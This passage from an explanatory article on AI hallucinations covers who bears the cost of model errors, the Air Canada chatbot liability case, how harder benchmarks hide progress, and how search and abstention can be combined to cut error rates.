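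A model's errors usually burden someone other than the company that pays for the computing. Hetzscholdt cites an estimate of $186 per employee per month for checking and redoing work. Axios adds that double-checking can use up the hours an AI tool saved. It also describes a March 2026 study which found that service workers failed to validate AI-generated content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

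In the earlier formula, L may be much smaller for a company than for its users, so the company may do less checking than would be worthwhile overall. Legal liability can change this. Air Canada had to compensate a customer, Jake Moffatt, after its chatbot wrongly told him he could buy a full-price ticket to travel to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount later. The airline says that chatbot predated generative AI, but the same incentive would apply to a newer one. Marcus argued in 2023 that the law should hold AI companies responsible for all such errors.

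### Harder tasks and falling rates

People also give better models harder work, such as longer reports. Suppose 2% of a model's claims are false and its reports contain 20 claims each, while 0.5% of its successor's claims are false and its reports contain 80. Both average 0.4 false claims per report, so a reader who counts errors per report will see no improvement, even though the newer model's claims are a quarter as likely to be false and its reports contain more information.

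Fan and colleagues built HalluHard because models with search had become too good at older tests, and Davis wrote mostly new problems for his 2025 test. Models can therefore be improving rapidly and still have a high error rate on the newest benchmark. That error rate shows where models still fail, but researchers have to repeat an old test to measure improvement.

The strongest evidence that a solution could be near is the results of such repeated tests and the range of methods that have worked. Google's hallucination rate on *AA-Omniscience* fell from 88% to 4% in about a year, though the test changed somewhat in that time. Queen and Zou found that 39 of 50 documented weaknesses had disappeared or lessened. Search removed most errors on short questions, and a short instruction not to guess removed most of the invented answers in the September 2026 extraction test.

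Developers can combine these remedies. Suppose a model would answer 100 of 1,000 questions wrongly from memory. If search corrects 80 of those answers and the model declines to answer half of the remaining 20, it gives 10 wrong answers, or 1%. This assumes that search introduces no new errors and that the model can still recognize its mistakes after searching. The second assumption may fail, because the remaining errors are likely to include misread sources and false claims that a web page seems to support.

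Further progress is hard to predict from past rates because some errors are harder to remove than others. Training a model to decline to answer when it has no relevant information may remove many errors quickly, but training it to detect that a court decision doesn't quite support a claim could take much longer. A forecaster who extends the recent trend assumes that the remaining errors will be as easy to remove as the earlier ones.
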